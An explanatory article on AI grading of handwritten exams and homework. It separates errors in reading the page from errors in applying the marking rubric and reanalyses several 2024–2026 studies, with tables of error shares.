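# Transcription Error and Rubric Error in AI Grading of Handwritten Work

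## What it means to divide a grader's errors into reading and judging

In AI grading of handwritten work, a language model that accepts images as well as text marks photographed or scanned student scripts against a marking scheme. Researchers have tried it on university exams and homework in calculus, physics, thermodynamics and circuit analysis, where solutions run to many lines and take teaching assistants a long time to mark. When the model's marks differ from a human examiner's, sometimes the model has misread the page, and sometimes it has read the page correctly but misapplied the marking scheme. Researchers disagree about how many of the errors come from each cause and whether the distinction is worth making.

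A small invented case shows the difference. A question asks for the value of x when 4x + 9 = 6, and a student writes:

> 4x + 9 = 6
>
> 4x = −3
>
> x = −0.75

The marking scheme, or rubric, offers one mark for each of three things:

1. collecting the numbers on one side of the equation
2. dividing both sides by 4
3. giving the correct value of x

The grader also has an answer key, which ends in x = −3/4. The student has earned all three marks, but the grader gives only two. It may have missed a faint minus sign and correctly marked "x = 0.75" wrong. Or it may have read −0.75 correctly but failed to recognise that it equals −3/4. The student loses the same mark either way, so a score of 2 out of 3 doesn't show which error occurred.

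AI graders make both kinds of error in practice. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, a study of homework from a circuit analysis course, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical misreading in which −V is read as V. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) report that some models marked students wrong for writing a rounded decimal where the key had an exact fraction. On another question in that study, the rubric accepted either a vector or its negation, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 occasionally rejected a valid negation.

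In the reading stage, the grader establishes what is on the page, and in the judging stage, it applies the rubric to what it has read. A transcription error is a mistake in reading, and a rubric error is a mistake in judging work that was read correctly. A rubric item is one separately marked criterion, such as "gives the correct value of x".

Besides misread symbols, Levine and colleagues count text that the model missed or invented as transcription errors. Misdescribed drawings also belong in this category. In over-correction, the model transcribes a student's mistake as if the line were correct, which favours the student. A masked error is a misreading that doesn't change the mark. For example, if the grader reads the 6 in the student's first line as a b but reads the rest properly, it may still judge all three rubric items correctly.

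### Counting right and wrong decisions

Studies decide whether a grader's mark is wrong by comparing it with a reference mark given by a person. In Levine and colleagues' study, the course instructors, who also co-wrote the paper, gave the reference marks. An "error" in this literature is therefore a disagreement with a human marker, who may be the one who made the mistake.

Suppose twenty students answer the question above, and each answer is graded on three rubric items, for a total of 60 decisions. The human marker gives credit on 45 and withholds it on 15. The AI grader's decisions match the human's on 54 of the 60, so its rubric-item accuracy is 90 percent. Of the six disagreements, two are false positives, where the AI gives credit that the human withholds, and four are false negatives, where the AI withholds credit that the human gives.

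Levine and colleagues divide all of these counts by the total number of items, so false positives come to about 3 percent and false negatives to about 7 percent, and these add up to 100 percent with the accuracy. The standard statistical "false positive rate" would instead divide the two false positives by the 15 items the human refused, which gives 13 percent. Levine and colleagues also count whether the grader ticked an item, and a tick gives credit only if the item earns marks. At least one of their rubrics had an item for "Blurry or bad photo", where a tick records a fault.

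Dividing the errors by stage is a further step, and its denominator is the number of errors. Levine and colleagues assigned errors to a stage by examining the model's output text. If five of the six disagreements are misreadings and one is a misjudgement, transcription errors make up 83 percent of the errors. This share doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, since a grader with 99 percent accuracy and one with 70 percent could both have it. It is also sensitive to single classifications when there are few errors. If one of the five misreadings were reclassified as a misjudgement, the share would fall to 67 percent.

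Errors are counted by item, even though students mostly care about totals, because a grader that wrongly gives one item and wrongly refuses another can still reach the correct total. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about courses that use each criterion as evidence for a particular learning outcome. Its criteria carry maximum marks from 0.5 to 4, with fractions allowed, so a decision can be slightly or badly wrong. The paper reports the average size of the gap in marks as well as measures of agreement.

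Misreading can lower a student's score, as the lost minus sign does, but it can also raise it. Levine and colleagues found that models sometimes invented text resembling the reference solution, especially when a photograph was blurred or rotated, and this inflated scores. Rubric errors can also raise or lower a score. In the same study, some models transcribed an answer accurately and then accepted it although required elements were missing. Counts of false positives and false negatives are therefore not enough to identify which stage failed.

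### Two designs of grader

A two-stage grader assigns reading and judging to separate models, an arrangement that Sun and colleagues call widely used. In the version they describe, a vision model transcribes the image into a text file, copying words and equations verbatim and describing any circuit diagram in prose, including how the components connect and what labels the student added. A second model receives that file along with the problem, the reference solution and the rubric, but not the image. It lists the kinds of mistake it found and the deduction for each. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for all the marking and six different models in turn for the transcription.

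This design saves the transcription and the marks as separate documents. Anyone can compare the transcription with the handwritten page and find the missing minus sign without considering the marks. They can also correct the transcription and run the marking again.

Reading and judging errors are not fully separable, though, because the judging stage can compensate for a misreading. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a two-stage grader on calculus quizzes at UC Irvine. The system transcribed the working and the boxed final answer separately. The box offered little context, so the model was more likely to misread it, and a correct answer could reach the marking model as a wrong one. They addressed this partly by changing the rubric to allow small discrepancies in the box when the working clearly supported the right value.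 In the invented case above, a marking model given 4x = −3 followed by x = 0.75 might restore the mark on those grounds, even though the transcription would still be wrong.

A one-call grader reads and judges the work in a single response. For each criterion, Tonmoy and colleagues give their model the answer image, the question with its reference answer, the criterion with descriptions of its levels, and the maximum mark. The model returns a score and a short justification, but no transcription. If such a grader marked the equation above and wrote "final value incorrect", a teacher would have to guess whether it had misread the equation or misjudged it.

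Other one-call graders leave more behind. Levine and colleagues instruct the model to transcribe and assess in the same call, so its output often restates the student's working before discussing the rubric. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 mark scanned exam pages and collected scores and comments. In a second round they also asked for the place where the credited evidence appeared, a confidence label and a flag for human review. The report template that Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, devised has a plain-text summary of the student's answer, an explanation that cites the lecturer's numbered rules, and a scoring line. (Theirs is a hybrid: three separate calls each grade the scan, and a supervising model merges the results.)

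These summaries resemble transcriptions, but the mark doesn't necessarily depend on them. In a two-stage grader, the marking model receives the student's work only as a transcription. A model that writes the summary and the mark in a single response has access to the page, the rubric and usually the answer key throughout.

### From separate recognition to single calls

In the earlier studies, recognition was a separate and difficult step. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, converted the scripts of 252 students at ETH Zurich into the typesetting language LaTeX before GPT-4 graded the text. They tried converting with MathPix, a specialised recogniser for mathematics, combined with the vision model GPT-4V, and with GPT-4V alone. They found conversion the greatest challenge. In one badly written line,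 MathPix read a temperature of 0.003 °C. Five passes of GPT-4V over the same line gave 0.2036 four times and "0.203 kg" once.

Graders that read and mark the work in a single call appeared in the same year. In *Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams*, Caraeni, Scarlatos and Lan (2024) gave GPT-4o scanned pages from 18 students' probability exams. When it marked clearly correct answers wrong, they could only suggest that it had struggled with the handwriting, or perhaps with the length of the solutions. Kortemeyer had also switched to a single call by 2025. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) sent GPT-5 an image of the student's work together with an image of the rubric. The 2026 graders of Levine, Tonmoy and Pathak and their colleagues also mark directly from the image.

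The reasons for the move are plausible but not settled. Levine and colleagues cite earlier findings that one call is more accurate than two. Tonmoy and colleagues argue that a text-only transcription can lose diagrams, spatial layout and crossed-out work, although they did not measure that loss. Two-stage grading has continued, with better transcription models. In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced MathPix with GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, after comparing the two on 171 difficult solutions. GPT-4.1-mini produced acceptable transcriptions 84 percent of the time and MathPix 55 percent. *Assessing the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Pensieve Grader* (2026) describes a system that transcribes responses and then marks them against a rubric, and that more than 20 institutions have used on over 300,000 responses.

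### Why measurement specialists ask where an error came from

Specialists call the thing a test is supposed to measure its construct. For the question above, the construct is the ability to solve a linear equation. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes construct-irrelevant variance, which is consistent differences between people's scores that come from something other than the construct. One of his examples is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score too low. He called this irrelevant difficulty. Its opposite, irrelevant easiness, makes scores too high, as when a stray clue in the question gives the answer away.

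Handwriting that a model cannot read is this kind of irrelevant difficulty, and it produces false negatives. Over-correction is irrelevant easiness and produces false positives. In both cases, the mark partly measures the student's penmanship or the quality of the photo.

The word "reliably" matters here because a student has the same handwriting in every exam, so a grader that has trouble reading it will penalise that student repeatedly. A blurred photograph may affect a student only once. In one of the courses Levine and colleagues studied, some images were blurred even though everyone used the same model of document camera. If blur occurs at random, it is closer to plain measurement error, which is unfair on the day but likely to even out over many exams. It becomes construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's full sense if it regularly affects the student with the worst phone.

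These errors predate AI. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) pooled nine comparisons, nearly all of which had teachers or trainee teachers score neater and messier copies of the same text. The less legible copies scored 0.76 of a standard deviation lower on average, with a gap of 1.03 for school pupils' writing and 0.39 for college students'. The texts were compositions, so the size of the effect may be different for algebra. But the messy copies were generally still readable, which suggests that poor legibility can lower a mark even when the marker has made out every word. In the terms used here, bad handwriting can cause a rubric error. A two-stage grader avoids this particular bias because its marking model is never given the handwriting, as the model in a one-call grader is.

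Replacing handwriting with type also affects scores, at least those given by human raters. *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* found that raters scored typed transcripts higher than the handwritten originals, whereas Graham and colleagues found that typed versions scored lower.

Transcription can also cause grading errors by leaving out part of a student's work. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999) names two main threats to a test's validity: measuring more than the intended construct, and failing to capture important parts of it. A transcription that omits the student's diagram from a question about drawing circuits is an example of the second.

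Construct-irrelevant variance can come from errors in judging as well as errors in transcription. A grader that rejects −0.75 because the key gives −3/4 penalises a preference for decimals, which has as little to do with solving equations as faint minus signs do. Human markers often overlook such differences. Sun and colleagues, citing a 2004 article by Haladyna and Downing on construct-irrelevant variance, suggest that their human grader may have overlooked minor irregularities of notation where the logic and the final answer were right. What counts as irrelevant is also open to argument. Messick noted that skill in communicating mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet belong to a broader construct that includes communication. An examiner who wants legible working could make the same argument about handwriting, though it would be much harder to make about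 camera focus.

### Four views of the division

Levine and colleagues hold that most errors are misreadings, including 87 percent of those in their best model, and that better images may therefore help more than better prompts. Another view is that most of the remaining errors are misjudgements, because many misreadings don't affect the mark and a marking model can disagree with an expert even when the transcription is flawless. A more sceptical view is that a one-call grader's errors can't be divided at all, because it produces no separate reading that could be right or wrong before it starts marking. An examiner may instead ask only whether the final marks lead to the same decisions as human marking. Pathak and colleagues offer this kind of evidence when they report that selecting India's Physics Olympiad team by GPT-5.5's marks gave the same five students as the official marks.

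## The view that most errors are misreadings

The most direct evidence for this view comes from Levine and colleagues, who collected 600 submissions to five questions in two courses at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They had three models (Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1) grade each submission in a single call.

Three of the questions came from a numerical methods course. Students answered them for extra credit in groups of three during a lecture and photographed their work with a laptop webcam or a phone. The other two came from proctored midterm exams in introductory dynamics, where students worked on scratch paper and uploaded it with a document camera. In both courses, students could preview the image before submitting, and the software gave different students different numbers.

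One strength of the study is that the researchers sorted every disagreement with the instructors' marks, not just a sample, into misreadings and rubric errors. However, they report no second coder, so nobody knows how often two people would have sorted the errors the same way. They also relied on the model's own account of what it had read, which may be poor evidence.

Across five questions and three models, misreadings made up at least 70 percent of the errors in fourteen of the fifteen combinations. The exception was GPT-5.1 on the question about an iterative solver, a program that approaches the solution of a set of equations step by step. Students had to give the error (the gap between the current estimate and the true solution) and the residual (how far the estimate is from satisfying the equations). The question didn't fix the order of subtraction, so answers with the signs reversed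 were also correct, but GPT-5.1 sometimes marked them wrong. It got 13 percent of the items on this question wrong, nearly all by withholding credit, and 76 percent of those errors were rubric errors. The other two models handled the reversed signs. Levine and colleagues found no other rubric rule that a model had fundamentally misunderstood.

The misreadings often had a visible cause. Some students in the lecture course wrote on a tablet and took blurry photographs of the screen. In the exams, the document cameras were sometimes out of focus or captured the paper while it was moving, and the models left out or garbled parts of the work. Some students uploaded pages sideways even though the software let them rotate the image. In one such case, a model invented a correct answer. Levine and colleagues found that transcriptions were much better when the photograph was clear.

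Some of the blurred pages were hard for the course staff to read too. Human markers could often guess the rest from the parts they could read, though Levine and colleagues admit this is subjective and can go wrong. So some "misreadings" in this study are disagreements with a person who was also guessing.

The rubric errors were more varied. They included the reversed signs, the incomplete answers that models accepted when the rubric was complex, and the rounded decimals that models rejected after miscalculating.

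### Where the 87 percent comes from

Levine and colleagues don't show how they calculated their headline figure of 87 percent for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, but their results for each question indicate how. The last two columns of the table below are estimates, made by multiplying the number of submissions by the number of rubric items and then by the paper's rounded percentages.

| Question | Submissions | Rubric items | Items wrong | Misreadings as share of errors | Errors (estimate) | Misreadings (estimate) |
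|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual (lecture) | 55 | 6 | 4% | 92% | 13 | 12 |
| Markov process (lecture) | 69 | 7 | 1% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Hessian matrix (lecture) | 122 | 9 | 1% | 100% | 11 | 11 |
| Vector projection (exam) | 242 | 5 | 11% | 71% | 133 | 95 |
| Rigid-body motion (exam) | 112 | 7 | 7% | 75% | 55 | 41 |
| All five | 600 | – | – | – | 217 | 164 |

The five shares average 87.6 percent, so the headline figure of 87 percent seems to give each question equal weight. But the 100 percent for the Markov question is based on about five errors, while the 71 percent for the vector question is based on about 133. Adding up the errors across all five questions gives 164 misreadings out of 217, or about 75 percent. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 74 to 77 percent.

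Three quarters is still a large majority. A second coder would have to reclassify about 56 of the 164 misreadings, or a third, as rubric errors before the two categories were equal in number. The lack of a second coder therefore makes the exact share uncertain, but it probably doesn't change the conclusion that most errors in these submissions were misreadings.

The recalculation does undo one of the paper's comparisons. Levine and colleagues report that rubric errors made up 28 percent of the GPT models' errors and only 13 percent of Gemini's. Adding up the errors the same way for all three models gives about 23 percent for the two GPT models together and 25 percent for Gemini.

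The two exam questions account for roughly 188 of Gemini's 217 errors, and on those questions the misreading share was 71 to 75 percent. On the three lecture questions, about 28 of 29 errors were misreadings. The difference may not come from the cameras, because the courses also differed in subject, stakes, and whether students worked alone. The exam cameras were all the same model, yet all three graders were less accurate on the exam questions than on at least two of the lecture questions. An instructor planning to use such a grader for exams should probably start from the exam figures.

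### Shares and rates

The share of errors due to misreading is different from how often the model misreads, though the two are easily confused. On the vector question, Gemini got 11 percent of the rubric items wrong, about 7.8 in every 100 because of misreading and 3.2 because of rubric errors. If a better camera halved the misreadings and changed nothing else, about 7.1 items in 100 would be wrong. The share of errors due to the rubric would rise from 29 to 45 percent, although the model would be judging exactly as well as before.

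The three models show the same thing. These figures are again estimates from the rounded table, for all five questions together:

| Model | Items wrong | Wrong through misreading | Wrong through rubric error | Misreading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 74% |

Misreadings make up almost the same share of errors for Gemini and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 made about 1.7 times as many misreadings and 1.8 times as many rubric errors as Gemini. GPT-5-mini has the highest share of misreadings, but it misread less often than GPT-5.1.

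A single question can also greatly change the share of errors that are misreadings. About a third of GPT-5.1's rubric errors came from the question on error and residual. Without that question, misreadings would make up about 80 percent of its errors. If the instructors had told students which way to subtract, the study might have reported a noticeably different split for this model, even though its ability to read and mark would have been the same.

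### The two-stage graders of 2024

The belief that reading is the weak point predates Levine and colleagues' study. In *AI-assisted Automated Short Answer Grading of Handwritten University Level Mathematics Exams*, Liu, Chatain and colleagues (2024) used a two-stage grader on 54 students' answers to a mock exam at ETH Zurich. In most of their trials, they cut the answer boxes out of the scans, transcribed them with MathPix or GPT-4V, and had GPT-4 mark the text. On average, the marks matched the human marks 51 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the set-up.

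The system often failed to find any answer. On the first problem, students left 6 percent of the boxes empty, but MathPix found no text in 19 percent of all the boxes, and GPT-4V found none in 35 or 67 percent, depending on a setting that controls how random its output is. Students had written across the borders of the boxes and into the margins of other problems. Liu and colleagues treated a box with no recognised text as unanswered and left it out of the analysis. Their accuracy of around 60 percent therefore covers only the answers the system found, and poor reading presumably did more damage than that figure reflects. Transcribing whole pages missed fewer answers, but GPT-4V then sometimes mistook the printed question for a student's answer.

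Even so, some of the errors came from the marking. On problem 5, the cropped-box set-ups missed only 11 percent of the boxes, fewer than on almost any other problem, yet their marks agreed with the human ones only 15 to 27 percent of the time. A system can find an answer and still misread it, so this result doesn't show whether the reading or the marking was at fault. A clearer example involves a grading rule that gave a point for finding that x = 1 is a root of x³ − x² + 4x − 4. A student answered 1, 4i and −4i. GPT-4 accepted 1 as correct but withheld the point because the other two roots were wrong, although a later rule covered those. It also got those roots wrong itself. When the researchers reworded the rule to tell it to ignore complex roots, it gave the point.

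Kortemeyer and colleagues had a similar mixture of problems with their thermodynamics exam. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when a straight line perfectly predicts the human marks from the AI's marks. With every script counted, R² reached 0.58 at best on the first problem, and 0.46 for the whole exam. An earlier study by Kortemeyer using made-up typed solutions had reached 0.84, which suggests that handwriting reduced agreement, though the made-up solutions were also wordier and closer to the model answers than real students' work.

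Researchers had the AI mark each script ten times, hoping that scripts with consistent marks would be safe to accept. Accepting only the more consistent half raised R² on the first problem to about 0.7. But some scripts received consistently low marks because the software had failed to decipher the handwriting and much of the working was missing. Repeated marking can't expose these errors because all ten attempts use the same faulty transcription. About 95 percent of the students the AI passed had also passed under human marking, but the AI passed only half of the students who should have passed. Missing working would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

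GPT-4 also made mistakes unrelated to handwriting. It lost track of items on a problem with a 22-item rubric. In one case it awarded 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points for the parts of a problem and gave the total as 11.5 instead of 11. Kortemeyer and colleagues had good reason to call conversion the greatest challenge, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues sorted individual errors by cause. Their results are also dated, because GPT-4V was far worse at reading handwriting than the models that Levine and colleagues tested.

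### Correcting the transcription

Two studies of schoolchildren's work tested more directly how much misreading affects the marks. In each, a model marked the same answers twice, once from a machine transcription and once from one that people had made or corrected.

In *Evaluating Vision–Language and Large Language Models for Automated Student Assessment*, Aisyah, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) collected 646 mathematics and English answer sheets from fourth-grade pupils at six Indonesian schools. Teachers and GPT-4o each transcribed the sheets. GPT-4o matched the teachers' transcription exactly for 65 percent of the short answers in English, but for only 25 percent in mathematics. Four language models then marked both sets of transcriptions. The table gives the average error in the total score, in points out of 100.

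| Marking model | English, GPT-4o's transcription | English, teachers' transcription | Maths, GPT-4o's transcription | Maths, teachers' transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 14.5 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 14.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek (671B) | 11.9 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

The mathematics results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek are among the strongest evidence for the misreading view. Giving the models a correct transcription removed 80 to 90 percent of the error. In English, it removed only a third of GPT-4o's error and about 43 percent of DeepSeek's.

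Llama's marks in mathematics became much worse when it received the correct transcription, probably because its errors then stopped cancelling out. With GPT-4o's transcription, Llama's error on the total was smaller than its error on any of the three question types (multiple choice, short answer and essay), which can happen only if marks that were too high on one type made up for marks that were too low on another. Something similar may have happened on the mathematics essay questions, where GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek were all less accurate with the teachers' transcription.

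GPT-4o also made much larger errors grading rural pupils' English than urban pupils', even when it worked from the teachers' transcription, so its handwriting recognition did not cause the gap. Its average error was 0.8 points for urban pupils and 23.1 for rural ones. Aisyah and colleagues suggest that rural pupils' grammar and writing style may have confused the models.

Tan, Zhang and Mu (2024), in *Error Tolerance in Automatic Short Answer Grading with Large Language Models*, found a smaller effect in Chinese-language exams taken by 410 fourth and fifth graders at one school. They transcribed the exams with Baidu's handwriting recognition, then corrected the output by hand, restoring missing characters and removing printed questions and crossed-out answers. The model ERNIE 4.0 marked both versions. On questions worth two to four points, correcting the transcription cut the average grading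 error from 0.48 to 0.36 points, so about three quarters of the error remained.

Correction reduced the error by about a third (from 0.40 to 0.27) on questions that asked pupils to write a sentence with a given structure, but by only about a sixth (from 0.64 to 0.54) on questions about an article they had read. The rubric for the reading questions didn't include a requirement that answers be relevant to the article. The teachers took this for granted, but ERNIE gave credit to irrelevant answers. Misreadings in the uncorrected text offset this leniency, so ERNIE's marks on these questions averaged only 0.02 points below the teachers'. With the corrected text, they averaged 0.23 points above.

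These percentages aren't directly comparable with Levine and colleagues' 75 percent, because Tan and colleagues measured how much the average error shrank, whereas Levine and colleagues counted individual errors and assigned each one a cause. But the two school studies suggest when the misreading view is likely to hold. When a question has a definite answer and the rubric specifies what earns credit, a model that has read the work correctly has few other ways to make a mistake. Levine and colleagues' questions were of this kind, as were the fractions on the Indonesian mathematics test. Reading comprehension leaves more to the marker's judgement, so a perfect transcription helps less.

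### Newer models

Levine and colleagues chose three models that were cheap enough for routine use, and all three are now old. *Introducing AI grading*, from PrairieLearn, the teaching platform on which they ran their grader, lists the newer GPT 5.4-mini, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If newer models read handwriting better but judge answers no better, misreadings will make up a smaller share of errors than they did in the study.

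Reading problems still occur. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade handwritten computer graphics exams in a mixture of Arabic and English. On a sample of 20 papers, the AI's totals differed from AlGhamdi's own by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. AlGhamdi names three recurring failures, two of which involve reading the page. The model could have trouble identifying a student's final choice when a multiple-choice answer had been changed, and it could focus on the wrong region when grading hand-drawn diagrams. The third is a failure of judgment, in which the model gave credit for keywords without checking that the student understood the concept.

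Scanned exam pages marked by a strong model are a harder test of this view, because scanning removes much of the blur and rotation that affected Levine and colleagues' graders. When Pathak and colleagues reviewed the larger disagreements between GPT-5.5 and the official physics marks, most of the recurring causes they listed concerned how much credit an answer deserved.

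## The view that most remaining errors are misjudgements

The disagreements over credit that Pathak and colleagues listed fit a different view, which is that once a model reads handwriting well, most of its remaining grading errors come from misapplying the rubric. Sun and colleagues could test this on circuit analysis homework because they had a checked record of what each student wrote, which Levine and colleagues lacked.

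Their main experiment used 513 solutions that 11 students wrote to 62 textbook problems. Doctoral students who knew the course checked a transcription of each solution against the original page and corrected it to produce a reference transcription. GPT-5.1 then marked all 513 solutions seven times, once using the reference transcriptions and once using each of six vision models' transcriptions. The rubric and answer key stayed the same, so any improvement in its marks with the reference transcriptions must come from either more accurate transcription or chance variation in its output. In this kind of experiment, called a substitution test, researchers replace the output of one stage with a correct version and count how many final errors disappear.

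### What a correct transcription fixes

The rubric in this course deducts points for five kinds of mistake: wrong equations, flawed methods, wrong or missing units, miscalculations and incomplete work. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's deductions with the experts' at three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, GPT-5.1 and the experts agree if both find some mistake or both find none. At the middle level, both must find the same kinds of mistake. At the strictest, they must also deduct the same number of points for each kind. If an expert deducts 0.1 for an equation and 0.2 for the method, and GPT-5.1 deducts 0.1 and 0.3, they agree on the kinds of mistake but not on the points.

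Working from the reference transcriptions, GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 89.47 percent of solutions at the loosest level, 78.36 percent for kinds of mistake and 74.46 percent for exact points. When it also transcribed the work, agreement fell to 77.78, 65.50 and 61.99 percent.

At the loosest level, GPT-5.1 fell 22.22 percentage points short of full agreement using its own transcriptions and 10.53 points short using the reference transcriptions. Reading errors therefore accounted for 11.69 of the 22.22 points, or 53 percent. The same calculation gives 37 percent for kinds of mistake and 33 percent for exact points.

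With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the reader, agreement was already 87.91, 78.17 and 74.27 percent at the three levels, which left much less to gain from correct reading. Correct reading removed about 13 percent of the shortfall at the loosest level and about 1 percent at each of the other two.

The table shows how many of the 513 solutions GPT-5.1 and the experts disagreed on, since whole numbers are easier to compare than these percentages. The figure in brackets is the reduction when GPT-5.1 had the reference transcriptions instead.

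| Transcribed by | Any mistake | Kinds of mistake | Exact points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (reference) | 54 | 111 | 131 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 (13%) | 112 (1%) | 132 (1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 (27%) | 135 (18%) | 157 (17%) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 98 (45%) | 161 (31%) | 179 (27%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 114 (53%) | 177 (37%) | 195 (33%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 115 (53%) | 189 (41%) | 206 (36%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 128 (58%) | 200 (45%) | 221 (41%) |

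At the loosest level, misreading accounts for about half or more of the disagreements for the three models weakest at reading, but at the strictest level misjudgement accounts for most of them, whichever model did the reading.

This is quite different from Levine and colleagues' results, in which misreadings made up about 74 percent of GPT-5.1's errors, though a count of individual errors isn't directly comparable with a substitution test. Most of their rubric items were also checks for whether a particular element was present, which makes them more like the loosest level in the circuit study than the strictest.

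### Why strict marking and good reading shift the balance

When GPT-5.1 did the transcribing, replacing its transcriptions with the reference ones removed 60 disagreements at the loosest level, 66 on kinds of mistake and 64 on exact points. The number of disagreements due to misreading hardly changed as the standard became stricter, but the number that remained after correct reading rose from 54 to 111 to 131. The errors that stricter marking added were almost entirely errors of judgement.

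Sun and colleagues conclude from the same results that misreadings do more harm when marking is finer, because the gap in agreement between their best and worst readers widened from 12.86 percentage points at the loosest level to 17.35 at the strictest. They're right about the size of the gap, but judging errors grew faster, so even for the worst reader the share of errors due to misreading fell from 58 to 41 percent.

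The extra disagreements all come from flawed work, because GPT-5.1 and the expert have no deductions to disagree about when both find nothing wrong with a solution. With the reference transcriptions, which had been checked, both found a mistake but deducted differently in 77 solutions. About 72 percent of the students' solutions were correct and 143 were flawed, so these disagreements affected more than half of the flawed solutions. The number of such cases stayed between 70 and 93 whichever model did the transcribing.

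If "correct" means that the experts deducted nothing, a program that gave every student full marks would match the experts exactly on 370 of the 513 solutions. GPT-5.1 matched them on 382 with the reference transcriptions and on only 318 with its own.

Exact agreement is a demanding standard. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.1 deducted 0.04 points for an equation that lacked the factor 1/LC and 0.01 for an algebra slip. Another marker might reasonably treat the missing factor as a miscalculation, which would count as a disagreement at both of the stricter levels. Some of the 131 remaining disagreements probably involve a defensible choice by GPT-5.1, although a graduate teaching assistant met the standard on 81 percent of solutions.

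A better transcription model, like a better camera, reduces the share of errors that come from misreading. GPT-5.1 had 131 disagreements when it marked from correct transcriptions and 132 when it marked from Gemini 3 Pro's, so almost all the remaining errors were misjudgements. Both models came out in late 2025. A newer marking model might make far fewer misjudgements, and the same misreadings would then make up a larger share of the errors. The claim that most remaining errors are misjudgements therefore depends on which models transcribe and mark the work, and it could stop being true if marking models improved faster than transcription models.

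### How far to trust the subtraction

The 1 percent figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a difference of one solution, 132 against 131. Sun and colleagues ran each combination once, and GPT-5.1's output varies between runs, so a repeat could easily change the difference by more than one. The difference is also net, so it would be the same if the reference transcriptions corrected the marks on fifteen solutions and GPT-5.1 happened to mark fourteen others worse.

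A separate count suggests that something like this happened. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each transcription with the reference and list the misreadings. In a check on 186 transcriptions, this method caught about 91 percent of the errors that experts had marked. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.61 misreadings per solution, or roughly 313 in total, and 7.60 percent of them, about 24, led to a wrong grade. If each of the 24 made the exact points wrong on a different solution, misreading would account for 18 percent of the 132 disagreements. That is far above 1 percent, but more than four fifths of the disagreements would still come from judging.

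The reference transcriptions may themselves contain errors, because the experts made them by correcting a first draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who check a plausible draft tend to overlook some of its mistakes. If GPT-5.1 deducted marks because of a mistake the experts missed, the study would count that misreading as a misjudgement. The method may also make Gemini 3 Pro look more accurate than it is, since it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the drafts and could make similar mistakes. The size of these effects depends on how many errors the experts missed. Suppose missed errors caused disagreements over the exact points on 26 solutions, about one in twenty. Error-free transcriptions would then leave 105 disagreements, and misreading would account for about 20 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's total.

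Even a perfect transcription may leave out information. The experts who set the reference marks could see the student's circuit diagram, while GPT-5.1 had only a description in words. If the description was accurate but left out a detail that mattered, neither stage made a mistake in the ordinary sense, yet the subtraction assigns the error to judging.

All three problems overstate the share of errors that come from judging. Correcting for them could plausibly raise Gemini 3 Pro's misreading share from 1 percent to 20 percent. To overturn the result at the strictest level, misreadings would have to have caused at least 66 of the 132 disagreements, which would mean the experts had left a great many consequential errors in the transcriptions they checked.

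### Misreadings that don't change the mark

Gemini 3 Pro made at least one error in 37.62 percent of its 513 transcriptions, but its grading was still good because more than nine in ten of its errors were masked. Models that were worse at reading handwriting made more errors, and a larger proportion of those errors led to wrong grades. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smallest model, made an error in 85 percent of its transcriptions, and about a fifth of its errors led to a wrong grade.

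One student's solution shows why some misreadings matter and others may not. The student drew a capacitor, a resistor and an inductor connected in parallel, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described them as connected in series. If the rubric gives no credit for the drawing, this has no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed a minus sign. The student had written −c₁ − 3c₂ = 0 and found that c₁ = 3 and c₂ = −1, which is consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded c₁ − 3c₂ = 0, and the student's values don't satisfy that equation. A marker with only the transcription would see an algebra mistake that the student never made. (It also turned the student's closing "V, t ≥ 0" into "V + 20", which makes the final answer wrong.)

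Across the study, around 20 percent of misread symbols and characters affected the grade, compared with often less than 10 percent of misdescribed diagrams and errors in the wording or order of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the grader relies on matching symbols and makes little use of diagrams. The rubric could also produce this pattern, because deductions for equations, units and arithmetic all depend on symbols.

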